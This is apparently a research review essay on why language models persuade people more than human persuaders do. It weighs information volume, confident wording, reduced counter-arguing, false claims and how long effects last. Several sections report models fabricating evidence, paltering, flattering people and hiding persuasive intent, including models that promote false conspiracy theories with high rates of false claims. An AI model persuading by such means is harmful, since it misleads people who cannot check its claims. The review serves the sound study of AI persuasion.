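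Judging by their own reports, the skilled humans were not held back by choosing the wrong approach. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were 6.0 points less persuasive than the models' and no more persuasive than those in which the persuader relied on facts. This counts slightly against the view that facts are what persuade people, which predicts that the fact-led conversations should have gone better. However, self-reports are unreliable, and someone who intends to lead with facts may not manage to type many of them.

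The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the model that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the model would have written at important moments. The coached debaters trailed the models by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 points for the debaters in the first study. Coaching may have helped, but the researchers did not randomly assign it, so the debaters might also have improved through experience.

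The coached debaters had seen what a better reply looked like but still had to type their own. They wrote 59 words per message in 110 seconds, or about 32 words a minute, slightly slower than they or their colleagues had been without coaching. If the models' advantage came mainly from knowing what to say, watching the model should have helped the debaters more than it did. The result is more consistent with an advantage that comes from how much the models can say.

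### Slowing the model down

To test this directly, the researchers limited a model to messages about as short and as slow as the debaters'.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters, first study | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters, second study | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted model, second study | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
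| Unrestricted models | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The restricted model did no better than the coached debaters, so its lead over them fell to zero.

Matching the length was harder than it sounds, because models only loosely follow an instruction to write a certain number of words. The researchers corrected for this by changing the instruction every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, the next day's target was

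(*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*).

If the desired average was 51 words and the model had averaged 61 by the halfway point, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words. The model's average message length thus matched the debaters' over the whole study, though individual messages could be longer or shorter.

The comparison between the restricted and unrestricted models is the best evidence that volume matters, because the computer assigned participants to one or the other at random. The restricted model had the same knowledge and strategy but less space to use them. Over six turns, it writes about 330 words, while the unrestricted model writes about 1,760.

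But short messages also leave less room for everything else, and the delays may matter too. Six waits of 92 seconds add up to about nine minutes, during which a participant can think of objections or lose interest.

The limits also made the model seem more human, and participants rated the restricted model 7.5 points higher for human-likeness on a 100-point scale. The unrestricted model answered in under a second with 294 words, faster than a person could type, while the restricted model took a minute and a half to write 55 words. If people argue harder with a human than with a machine, the restricted model could have lost some of its persuasive effect for that reason, even if the number of facts made no difference.

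Restricting the model lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and ratings of enjoyment by 6.4. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the restrictions mainly affected information rather than warmth or rapport.

That is a reasonable reading, although people who were less persuaded may have rated everything lower. Ratings of feeling understood also fell by more than 6 points, which is not a small drop. The restricted model was probably less pleasant to talk to as well as less informative, so the experiment does not rule out that rapport contributed to persuasion.

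### From 37 claims to 12

The unrestricted models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted model about 12. In the 2025 UK studies, each additional claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, losing 25 claims should have cost the model

25 × 0.30 = 7.5 points,

but it lost only 4.2. So either the earlier figure is too high or additional claims are worth less when there are already many of them. The researchers' analysis assumes the latter, by relating persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims. On that scale every doubling is worth the same amount. If the number of claims accounts for the whole loss of 4.2 points, a doubling is worth about 2.6 points, and going from 12 claims to 24 helps more than going from 24 to 37.

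Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. It explained as much among the human groups alone, where differences between humans and machines, such as typing speed or an artificial tone, can't explain why some groups did better than others. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers considered both together, which suggests that padding a message would not have the same effect as adding claims.

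The researchers also estimated how far behind the humans would be if they had made as many claims as the models. With this adjustment and without the restricted model, the models' lead shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a human lead of 1.1 points to a model lead of 3.0. The number of claims could therefore explain all of the models' advantage or only about half of it.

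As with the 2025 results, nobody randomized the number of claims separately, so adjusting for it can also absorb the effects of other differences between persuaders. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a University of British Columbia interview about a study with 33 people, describes several such differences. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two by a human persuader and made more arguments. It also used longer words, agreed with people more often, gave practical help such as naming specific vegan brands, and came across as more pleasant. Because these differences occurred together, comparing humans with models can't show which difference persuades people.

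The experiment also put the humans under restrictions they would not always face in real life. To keep AI-generated text out of their messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the humans down. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send much more. If volume explains the models' advantage, some of their lead would come from these restrictions, which seriously limits what we can conclude about professional campaigners.

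### Sounding certain

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that models out-persuade humans by expressing more confidence. Telling someone that a lower speed limit is "absolutely the right policy" gives them no reason to support it, but it might still influence them if they take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

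In one experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, which included trivia, common illusions and forecasts. One group took the quiz alone. The others could chat about each question with a partner, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner had secret instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting, whereas people in many earlier comparisons had little to gain from persuading anyone.

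Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was promoting 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when the persuader was human. The difference was larger when the promoted answer was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%) than when it was right (88.6% against 85.1%). Since most people would choose the right answer anyway, a persuader has less room to increase the share who do.

To find out why Claude did better, the researchers used mediation analysis. This method estimates how much more of a feature Claude used than humans did, and how much more quiz takers complied when their partner used more of it. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of Claude's advantage that the feature might explain. A feature can't explain the advantage if Claude used no more of it than humans did, or if it didn't persuade people.

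Claude used maximizers, such as "absolutely", more densely than humans did, and quiz takers whose partners used them more densely complied more often. The product of these two associations was 1.5 percentage points, about a fifth of Claude's total advantage in this analysis. Boosters, hedges and how positive or negative the language was explained none of the advantage.

The effect of length is less clear. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans about 14. In an analysis of all the features together, length explained an estimated 4.8 points of the advantage and maximizers 1.4. But the interval for length ran from −1.4 to 10.9 points, which includes zero, so only the estimate for maximizers was statistically significant.

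The study offers good evidence that something associated with maximizers, though not necessarily certainty, had a small effect, but it leaves open whether length had a large one. The best estimate for length is more than three times as large as the one for maximizers. It is imprecise, probably because nearly all of Claude's chats were much longer than nearly all of the human ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of talking to Claude. The researchers did not count factual claims.

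Liu and colleagues are also cautious about the maximizers. Their software counted words without considering how the persuader used them, and the words may merely accompany some other feature that persuades people. They had not planned this analysis in advance. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more than Claude did. It was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders from the first experiment only when it argued for wrong answers, so a confident style is evidently not enough by itself.

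Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the test in their 2026 data, and the explanation failed at its first step. The models used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human persuaders did. They also used fewer hedges, so their language was not less certain in every respect. Adjusting for all three did not shrink the models' lead.

Both results can be right if certainty persuades people but models don't always express more of it than humans do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sounded more certain than its human rivals in the quiz, so certainty could have contributed to its lead. The newer models sounded less certain in most respects than the debaters and canvassers, so their lead must have come from something else.

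The tasks also differ in how much a listener can learn from confidence. Suppose a quiz taker isn't sure whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra, and her partner writes, "It's definitely Canberra." She has a sensible reason to agree, because people who know a capital city usually say so without hesitation. Dana has much less reason to trust a campaign chatbot's certainty about a speed limit, since campaigns always sound certain. The quiz also allowed few other ways to persuade, because a question with one correct answer doesn't call for 37 claims. A policy gives a persuader more to discuss, including its benefits, drawbacks and precedents.

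Sounding certain therefore seems to give some models a small advantage in some tasks. It cannot be the general reason models out-persuade humans, because in 2026 they did so while using fewer words that express certainty. An experiment discussed earlier also supports this, though it was small. It found that stronger wording made little difference to how people used an AI's predictions.

### Arguing back less

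The remaining explanation is that people may argue back less with a chatbot than with a person. When Dana argues with a neighbor about the speed limit, she comes up with reasons for her own view, and each one makes her more sure of it. If she argues less with a chatbot, the same message could change her view more.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants talked with an AI instructed to change their minds. It presented itself as an AI to some participants and as a person to others. Those who thought they were talking to an AI were more persuaded. They also disagreed less openly, wrote fewer sentences with "but" or "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

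According to Tomaino, people like to change someone else's mind and think that an AI's mind can't be changed, so they see no point in arguing with it. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade their partner, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when the researchers replaced the conversation with a one-way message.

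These experiments isolate the listener's side better than any contest between humans and models can, because an AI did the persuading whichever label participants saw. A difference in knowledge, typing speed or style therefore can't explain the difference between the two groups, at least at the start. As the conversation went on, the AI would have been replying to more objections in one group than in the other, but because people in that group argued more. Tomaino describes the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear whether they could account for a lead of 4 to 6 points or only a fraction of it.

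Other research supports the idea that people listen differently to an AI, but not always for the same reason. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, an article from Stanford's business school, describes a study in which Tormala and Lu told some people that a message opposing their views came from an AI. Those people were more receptive to the message because they saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them, though this doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds. This explanation is based on trust, whereas Tomaino and Jung's is that people think arguing with an AI would be pointless.

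If people resist models less because they trust them, damaging that trust should make them resist more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who each held a misconception about economic policy and discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. ChatGPT persuaded people less when the researchers had first portrayed it as politically biased. It had much the same facts to offer both times, so the number of facts a model can supply doesn't fully determine how much it persuades people.

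Quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' experiment developed some resistance without being warned. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point per question, to about 4 by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers went along with Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. People may trust a fluent, confident model more than a person at first, then lose more of that trust when they catch it being wrong. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they suggest that people may also have grown tired of Claude's repetitive style.

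Some evidence suggests that the AI label doesn't matter much. In the conspiracy experiment that introduced the same model as either an AI tool or a human expert, belief fell by about the same amount with both labels. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The second result is easy to reconcile with Tomaino and Jung's, because people couldn't argue back to a written message whatever its label. The first is harder to reconcile, because people did have a conversation. Perhaps they thought an expert was as unlikely as an AI to change its mind, or perhaps the label's effect is too small to matter when the evidence is good.

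Lower resistance to the model might explain part of the result in the 2026 contest, too. Participants did not know whether their partner was a model, but many must have guessed when long replies arrived instantly, and they may have argued less as a result. The restricted model, which seemed more human, would then have met more resistance as well as making fewer claims. The main reason to doubt that this explains everything is that, among the groups of human persuaders, those that made more claims also did better.

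Volume could also reduce resistance without the listener thinking about AI. Anyone who receives 294 words and a dozen statistics at once has trouble answering them all, and may let most of them pass. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the models' long, rapid messages may have left people with less opportunity to evaluate and counter their claims. On this account, volume and low resistance are parts of the same explanation, since the model's volume lowers the listener's resistance. One might then expect the models' effects to fade faster than the human persuaders', but they did not.

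The rough parity in the older meta-analysis fits both explanations. When people read a single message of limited length, a model can't include more facts than a human writer, and the reader can't argue with either, so the model would have neither of the advantages it may have in a conversation.

### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing one factor at a time. The table shows what should happen to a model's lead over human persuaders if each explanation, on its own, accounted for all of it.

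| Change to the experiment | If models win through information | If models win through certainty | If models win because people see no point in arguing with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes 12 claims instead of 37, in messages of the same length | Lead shrinks | No change | No change |
| The model makes the same claims without words such as "absolutely" | No change | Lead shrinks | No change |
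| People believe that a person is sending the model's messages | No change | No change | Lead shrinks |
| Human persuaders can paste in prepared facts | Lead shrinks | No change | No change |

The last change, giving the human debaters a library of facts, would be particularly useful because it would give them one of the model's advantages and leave the model most of the others. Slowing the model down removed several at once. If debaters with the library caught up, that would be strong evidence for the volume explanation. If they stayed 4 points behind, that would count heavily against it. A spoken contest would be a rougher test of the same idea. At a normal speed of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say as much in two minutes as the models wrote in one message.

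Changing what people believe about their partner is harder, because few would believe a person typed 294 words in under a second. The researchers could delay every reply by the same amount and say that the person was choosing from prepared texts. They could also follow Tomaino and Jung and tell some people that the AI is open to persuasion. This requires no deception about who is writing if the model can change its position.

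The number of participants would be manageable. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 2-point effect with 80% probability takes about 4,900 conversations, half on each side of the comparison. The same 4,900 could test the claims, the wording and the label together if the experiment used all eight combinations, because every conversation would count toward all three comparisons. Testing whether a large number of claims matters more when people also argue less would take about four times as many conversations, roughly the 18,978 that Hackenburg and colleagues collected in their four studies.

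## Whether many facts work as reasons or as a sign of strength

Groups of persuaders that make more factual claims change more minds, whether they are people or models. But the number of claims doesn't show why listeners change their minds. Suppose the campaign's chatbot sends Dana a dozen facts about speed limits. She might change her mind because of the content of the facts, which would be persuasion by argument, or because there seem to be so many of them, which would only look like it. The transcript would be the same either way, and her rating afterwards might be too. To tell the difference, researchers need situations in which weighing evidence and being impressed by it would lead to different results.

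### Why more claims might persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations in their 2026 paper and acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might shift Dana's view a little, first the one about injuries and then the one about noise. Or most claims might do nothing, but a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to her. Or she might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

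The idea that a single claim does the work is easy to put into a formula. If each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that changes Dana's mind, the chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is

1 − 0.95^*n*,

which is 46% for 12 claims, 71% for 24 and 85% for 37. Each extra claim helps less than the one before, which is the pattern that Hackenburg and colleagues assumed in 2026 when they used the logarithm of the number of claims. But the other explanations can produce the same pattern. A persuader may use its best facts first, and someone who goes by quantity may see 24 claims and 37 claims as equally impressive.

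The explanations differ more in what they predict about false claims, repeated claims and how long the effect lasts.

| Why more claims persuade more | False claims | The same claims in new words | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim adds weight | Work as well as true ones, unless the listener can tell they are false | Add little | Much of the effect should remain |
| A longer list is more likely to include the claim that matters | Work as well as true ones, unless she can tell, and a persuader can invent one to fit her objection | Add little | The effect should last if she remembers that claim |
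| A long list looks like a strong case | Work as well as true ones, even if she could have spotted them by thinking | Work almost as well as new claims | Most of the effect should fade |

Dana would be reasoning if the claims added support for the conclusion or if one of them answered her objection. But all three explanations predict that false claims will persuade her as well as true ones when she can't tell them apart. Their predictions differ only for falsehoods that she could catch by thinking.

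Researchers could test this more cleanly by repeating claims. They could give some people 12 claims, others the same 12 claims made twice in different words, and others 24 different claims. If restating the claims persuaded people as much as adding new ones, people would be responding to quantity. We can't tell from the existing counts, because Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) extracted claims from each message separately, so a claim repeated in a later message could count twice.

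Older results are mixed. The small experiment by Wood and colleagues suggests that people take many facts as a sign of strength, because length alone swayed the students who knew little about the topic. In the UK studies, however, the extra claims from the norms prompt did not make it more persuasive, which suggests the opposite.

### The most persuasive models made more false claims

For the 2025 UK studies, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings of a sample of 198 messages correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. All 198 came from the older GPT-4o, so the ratings may be less reliable for other models.

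The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did overall. But the most persuasive prompt, which instructed the model to lead with information, also lowered accuracy. With this prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

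Other changes to the models show a similar but less regular pattern.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward modeling, open-source models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open-source models | +0.26, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information | −0.73, not significant | −2.5 |

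These results don't show that the false claims persuaded people. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. If the totals were 10 and 25, accurate claims rose from about 8 to about 16, and inaccurate ones from about 2 to about 10. People could have been responding to either increase. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of well-established ones, so the errors could be a byproduct of making so many claims.

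The fabrication test in the table's last row fits that idea, since instructing Llama to make things up did not help. But Llama barely followed the instruction. If it made ten claims per conversation, an increase of 2.5 percentage points would amount to one extra false claim in every four conversations. The test makes a large gain from this instruction unlikely, but we can infer little from it about a model that invents most of its evidence.

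The researchers also compared conditions with the same total number of claims but different numbers of inaccurate ones. The conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any study, which counts against the idea that models gain a special advantage from being free to lie. This doesn't establish that false and true claims are equally persuasive, because false ones could be less persuasive.

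Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can end up "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). Their warning appears in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the work of Lin and Hackenburg.

### Listeners rarely notice

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted accurate claims separately in their 2026 data. This count explained 75% of the variation in average persuasive effect across the 13 groups of persuaders, compared with 89% for the count of all claims. We would expect this gap if false claims also persuade, because the count of accurate claims leaves them out. But with only 13 groups, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

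Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with people's sense of having learned a lot as accurate claims were.

Participants therefore seem to have been almost unable to detect false claims about policy. This is not very surprising, since few people know how many homes a council approved last year, and a wrong figure usually looks as plausible as a right one. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models.

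### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theories

A stricter test is to have the same model argue for true and false conclusions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 3,996 Americans. It is the July revision of the January study that first reported that models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

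Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when the model argued for a theory, that theory was nearly always false.

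| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
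| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The experiments had no control group, so these figures show the change from before to after the conversation. Earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change among people who talked to a model about something else.

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it was on average about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. With the standard version, 22.8% of the claims for the theories and 4.5% of the claims against them were false, yet participants' beliefs still shifted about as far in both directions. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative. Costello and colleagues describe AI persuasion as "truth-blind from the receiver's side", meaning that statements that look like facts can persuade people whether or not they are true, because people can't check them during a conversation.

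Of the three newer models in the table, Gemini had the largest share of false claims when promoting theories and persuaded people least, while Claude had the smallest share and persuaded them most. Part of the difference may be that Claude followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, compared with 88% for Gemini. GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, mostly argued against the theory or refused when instructed to promote it, and belief in that group fell by 14 points.

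### What happened when the model had to be truthful

In the study, telling GPT-4o to be truthful cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one. The reduction was partly because GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

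Even when it did argue for the theory, it kept only 64% of the standard model's effect, or about 7.6 points. These figures roughly reproduce the overall result:

(0.85 × 7.6) + (0.15 × −14.4) ≈ 4.3 points,

compared with the 4.6 points that the researchers found.

This drop helps to distinguish between the explanations. Across both sides of the argument, GPT-4o made an average of 12.0 specific, checkable claims per conversation with the instruction and 12.6 without it. If people had responded only to the number of claims, promoting the theories should have worked almost as well as before. It worked less well, probably because accurate facts give weaker support to a false conclusion. So participants seem to have noticed how well the claims supported the theory, even though they could not tell which claims were false.

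Other explanations are possible. A model instructed to be truthful may also hedge more, and the averages combine both sides of the argument, so they could hide a drop in the number of claims made for the theories. The experiment also recruited its participants separately, and they were on average about eleven years younger than those in the two earlier experiments.

Accurate claims can still mislead. Costello and colleagues looked at the conversations in which the model argued for a theory, and took the quarter with the most accurate claims. Belief in the theory rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments, and by 5.1 points in the one where they told the model to be truthful. They call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model can truthfully report that a government once ran a secret program and leave the listener to infer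 that it is running another, which checking each claim for accuracy would not catch.

### Large changes and corrections

The average effects were similar, but individual changes were distributed differently. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Small changes were more common when the model promoted the theory. Costello and colleagues think promoting a theory convinced many people that it might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it more completely.

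We would expect a few large changes in belief if a single claim persuades people. Someone who suspects a cover-up because of a single odd detail may drop the idea once she hears an innocent explanation of that detail. It would be harder for the model promoting a false theory to produce an equally decisive claim. But people started at an average of 55, so they also had slightly more room to move down than up.

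After a model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model might have used false information and gave them a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. Belief then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its starting level. One person's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 after they read fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

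The correction more than reversed the average effect, but it didn't leave people as skeptical as direct debunking did in the first experiment, where people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point. This isn't a fair comparison, because the correction addressed the model's false claims rather than the person's own reasons for suspecting a conspiracy. People also received the correction immediately, whereas misinformation outside an experiment might go uncorrected for months.

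In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favor of the theory by 24 percentage points. The models that promoted theories increased it by 9 points at most, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may not have believed the theories strongly enough to support them in public, or they may have worried about looking foolish.

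### Reasoning well from a false premise

Even if true and false claims persuade equally well, listeners may still be reasoning, because someone can reason well from a premise she can't check.

Suppose Dana thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the main roads will keep their current limit. If they do, she would put the chance that the policy is a good one at 70%, and if they don't, at 40%. Before the conversation, her overall estimate is

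(1/3 × 70%) + (2/3 × 40%) = 50%.

The chatbot then tells her that the main roads will keep their limit. She mostly believes it, and is now 80% sure. Her new estimate is

(0.8 × 70%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 64%.

Dana has weighed the evidence correctly, and she would have moved by the same 14 points if the chatbot had made up the exemption. Her reasoning can establish how far a claim should move her if she believes it, but not whether the claim is true.

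If she later finds out that there is no exemption, her estimate should fall to 40%, which is lower than where she started. In the conspiracy experiments, participants' belief also fell below its starting point after the corrections, which is consistent with good reasoning. This doesn't prove that they reasoned this way, because the correction also gave them new arguments and told them that the first model might have misled them.

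Dana's reasoning depends on how far she should trust the chatbot. If it would mention an exemption whether or not one existed, its message is no evidence that one exists, and she should stay at 50%. In the UK studies, the models had instructions to hide that they were trying to persuade people, so participants lacked information that should have made them more suspicious. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Both results make sense if people treat a model's claims as testimony and weigh them by how much they trust the source.

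To find out whether people reason, researchers need to test them on falsehoods they have some chance of catching. It is a separate question whether using false facts on someone who reasons well is manipulation.

### When people can catch a falsehood

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. For each of these questions, the researchers assigned the advisor an answer to argue for, which could be right or wrong.

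When the model disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was right and 71% of the time if its answer was wrong. According to the researchers' analysis, the advantage of being right was about 1 percentage point with participants who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points with those who were 90% confident.

Nearly all of that difference came from people who had started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's predicted success fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who had started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Stubbornness alone would not explain this, because stubborn people should resist the truth as much as they resist falsehoods. The result suggests that people who understand a question can use what they know to reject a bad argument, while people who are guessing can't. The researchers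 did not plan this analysis in advance.

The advantage also seems to require an exchange of arguments. In one experiment, some participants received only a hint that named an answer without explaining it. Among participants who never learned whether their advisor had been right, conversations were persuasive 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones, while hints were persuasive 25% and 32% of the time. Each person's advisor was either always right or always wrong in these rounds, so some of the gap could reflect what people had concluded about it in earlier rounds. Still, true answers had no advantage when people received only a hint, which gave them nothing to examine except the advisor's word. Hints also persuaded people much less often than conversations did, so people weren't simply deferring to the AI.

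Models may weaken this defense by making false answers sound better than a person could. In the experiment with human advisors, people succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33% when they argued for a false one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Some falsehoods are hard for anyone to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. When instructed to argue for day 5, GPT-4.5 abandoned that answer in about half of the conversations. Participants can check this claim in their heads, but they can't check an invented statistic about road accidents that way. Most of the claims in the UK studies were probably more like the statistic.

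### When people keep trusting a bad advisor

Other results from Jones and colleagues are harder to reconcile with careful reasoning. In their first experiment, the researchers told participants the correct answer after every round. Participants who saw the model argue for the wrong answer four times out of four rated it as unreliable, at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still adopted its answer on the fifth question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants could find the right answer by choosing the opposite of what an always-wrong model recommended.

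Participants were nearly guessing on that fifth question, with an average confidence of about 21%, and GPT-4.5 gave them a fluent argument. In a later experiment where people started out confident and correct, only 21% followed a model that had been wrong every time. A specific argument can therefore outweigh what people know about its source, especially if they have no strong view of their own.

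Without feedback, people did not learn to distrust the model. In the early rounds they accepted its false answers less often than its true ones, but on the last question, people whose model was always wrong followed it as often as people whose model was always right. Perhaps those who rejected a false answer were confident enough to keep their own but not confident enough to conclude that the model was wrong.

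People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as experts in the subject were not. This suggests that some participants went along with the model because engaging with its arguments took effort, although the study did not establish that people with a higher need for cognition were better at telling true answers from false ones. In the transcripts, models succeeded more often when they used flattery, while mathematical arguments did not predict success. The researchers did not randomize these tactics.

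Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, and most of the experiments used undergraduates. People might examine a model's arguments more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them.

### What is left after a month, and after ten

In the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people form by thinking about arguments should last longer than opinions based on a cue. Researchers have therefore followed up with participants to see how much of the change in opinion remains.

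| Study | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs, 2024 | 2 months | About all of the reduction |
| UK policies, 2025 | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| Election candidates, 2025 | More than a month | About a third of the effect |
| UK policies, 2026, models | 5 to 10 months | 14% of the effect |
| UK policies, 2026, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5% of the effect |

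The election result comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*). The 2025 result for UK policies covers only conversations with GPT-4o. In the 2026 follow-up, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

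The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost the same share of it every month, the 39% that remained after one month would fall to 15% after two months and almost nothing after ten. But in the 2026 study, 14% remained after a median of ten months. The two studies used different models, so this is only a rough comparison. Most people could be returning to their earlier views within weeks while a few change their minds permanently.

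Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain if participants were answering carelessly or telling researchers what they wanted to hear. The models' effect also did not appear to fade faster than the human persuaders', which might have happened if long, rapid messages had discouraged critical thinking.

That comparison is too imprecise to show much. The intervals around the later effects are consistent with the models keeping about 3% to 26% of their original effect, and the human persuaders keeping 0% to 26%. The follow-up could have come out the same whether people thought equally hard in both kinds of conversation or less hard with the models.

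How long an opinion lasts also doesn't reliably show how someone formed it. Dana might carefully weigh the fact that main roads will keep their limit, then return to her old view because she has forgotten that fact by the summer or heard good arguments from the other side. The chatbot's effect would fade even though she had reasoned well. An opinion can also last without good reasons behind it. When Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's survey answers, having to explain the altered answers led to lasting changes in attitude.

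The effects of the conspiracy dialogues may have lasted longer because of their subject. A person who learns why a building collapsed is unlikely to hear the opposite argued every week, but people regularly hear new arguments about taxes and immigration. The dialogues also answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory, so people may have remembered the answers better than a list of 20 facts about a policy they had never thought about. To separate these possibilities, researchers could give everyone the same number of arguments about one policy, strong for some people and weak for others, and ask for their opinions again a month later. If the effects of the strong arguments lasted longer, neither the subject nor the number of claims could explain the difference.

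## Whether what changes opinions also changes actions

Nearly all the evidence that models persuade through facts comes from opinions people report in surveys. But much of the harm people fear from AI persuasion would come from what people do, such as whom they vote for, what they buy, or whether they send money to a stranger. A change of opinion may not lead to action, and people can also act without one.

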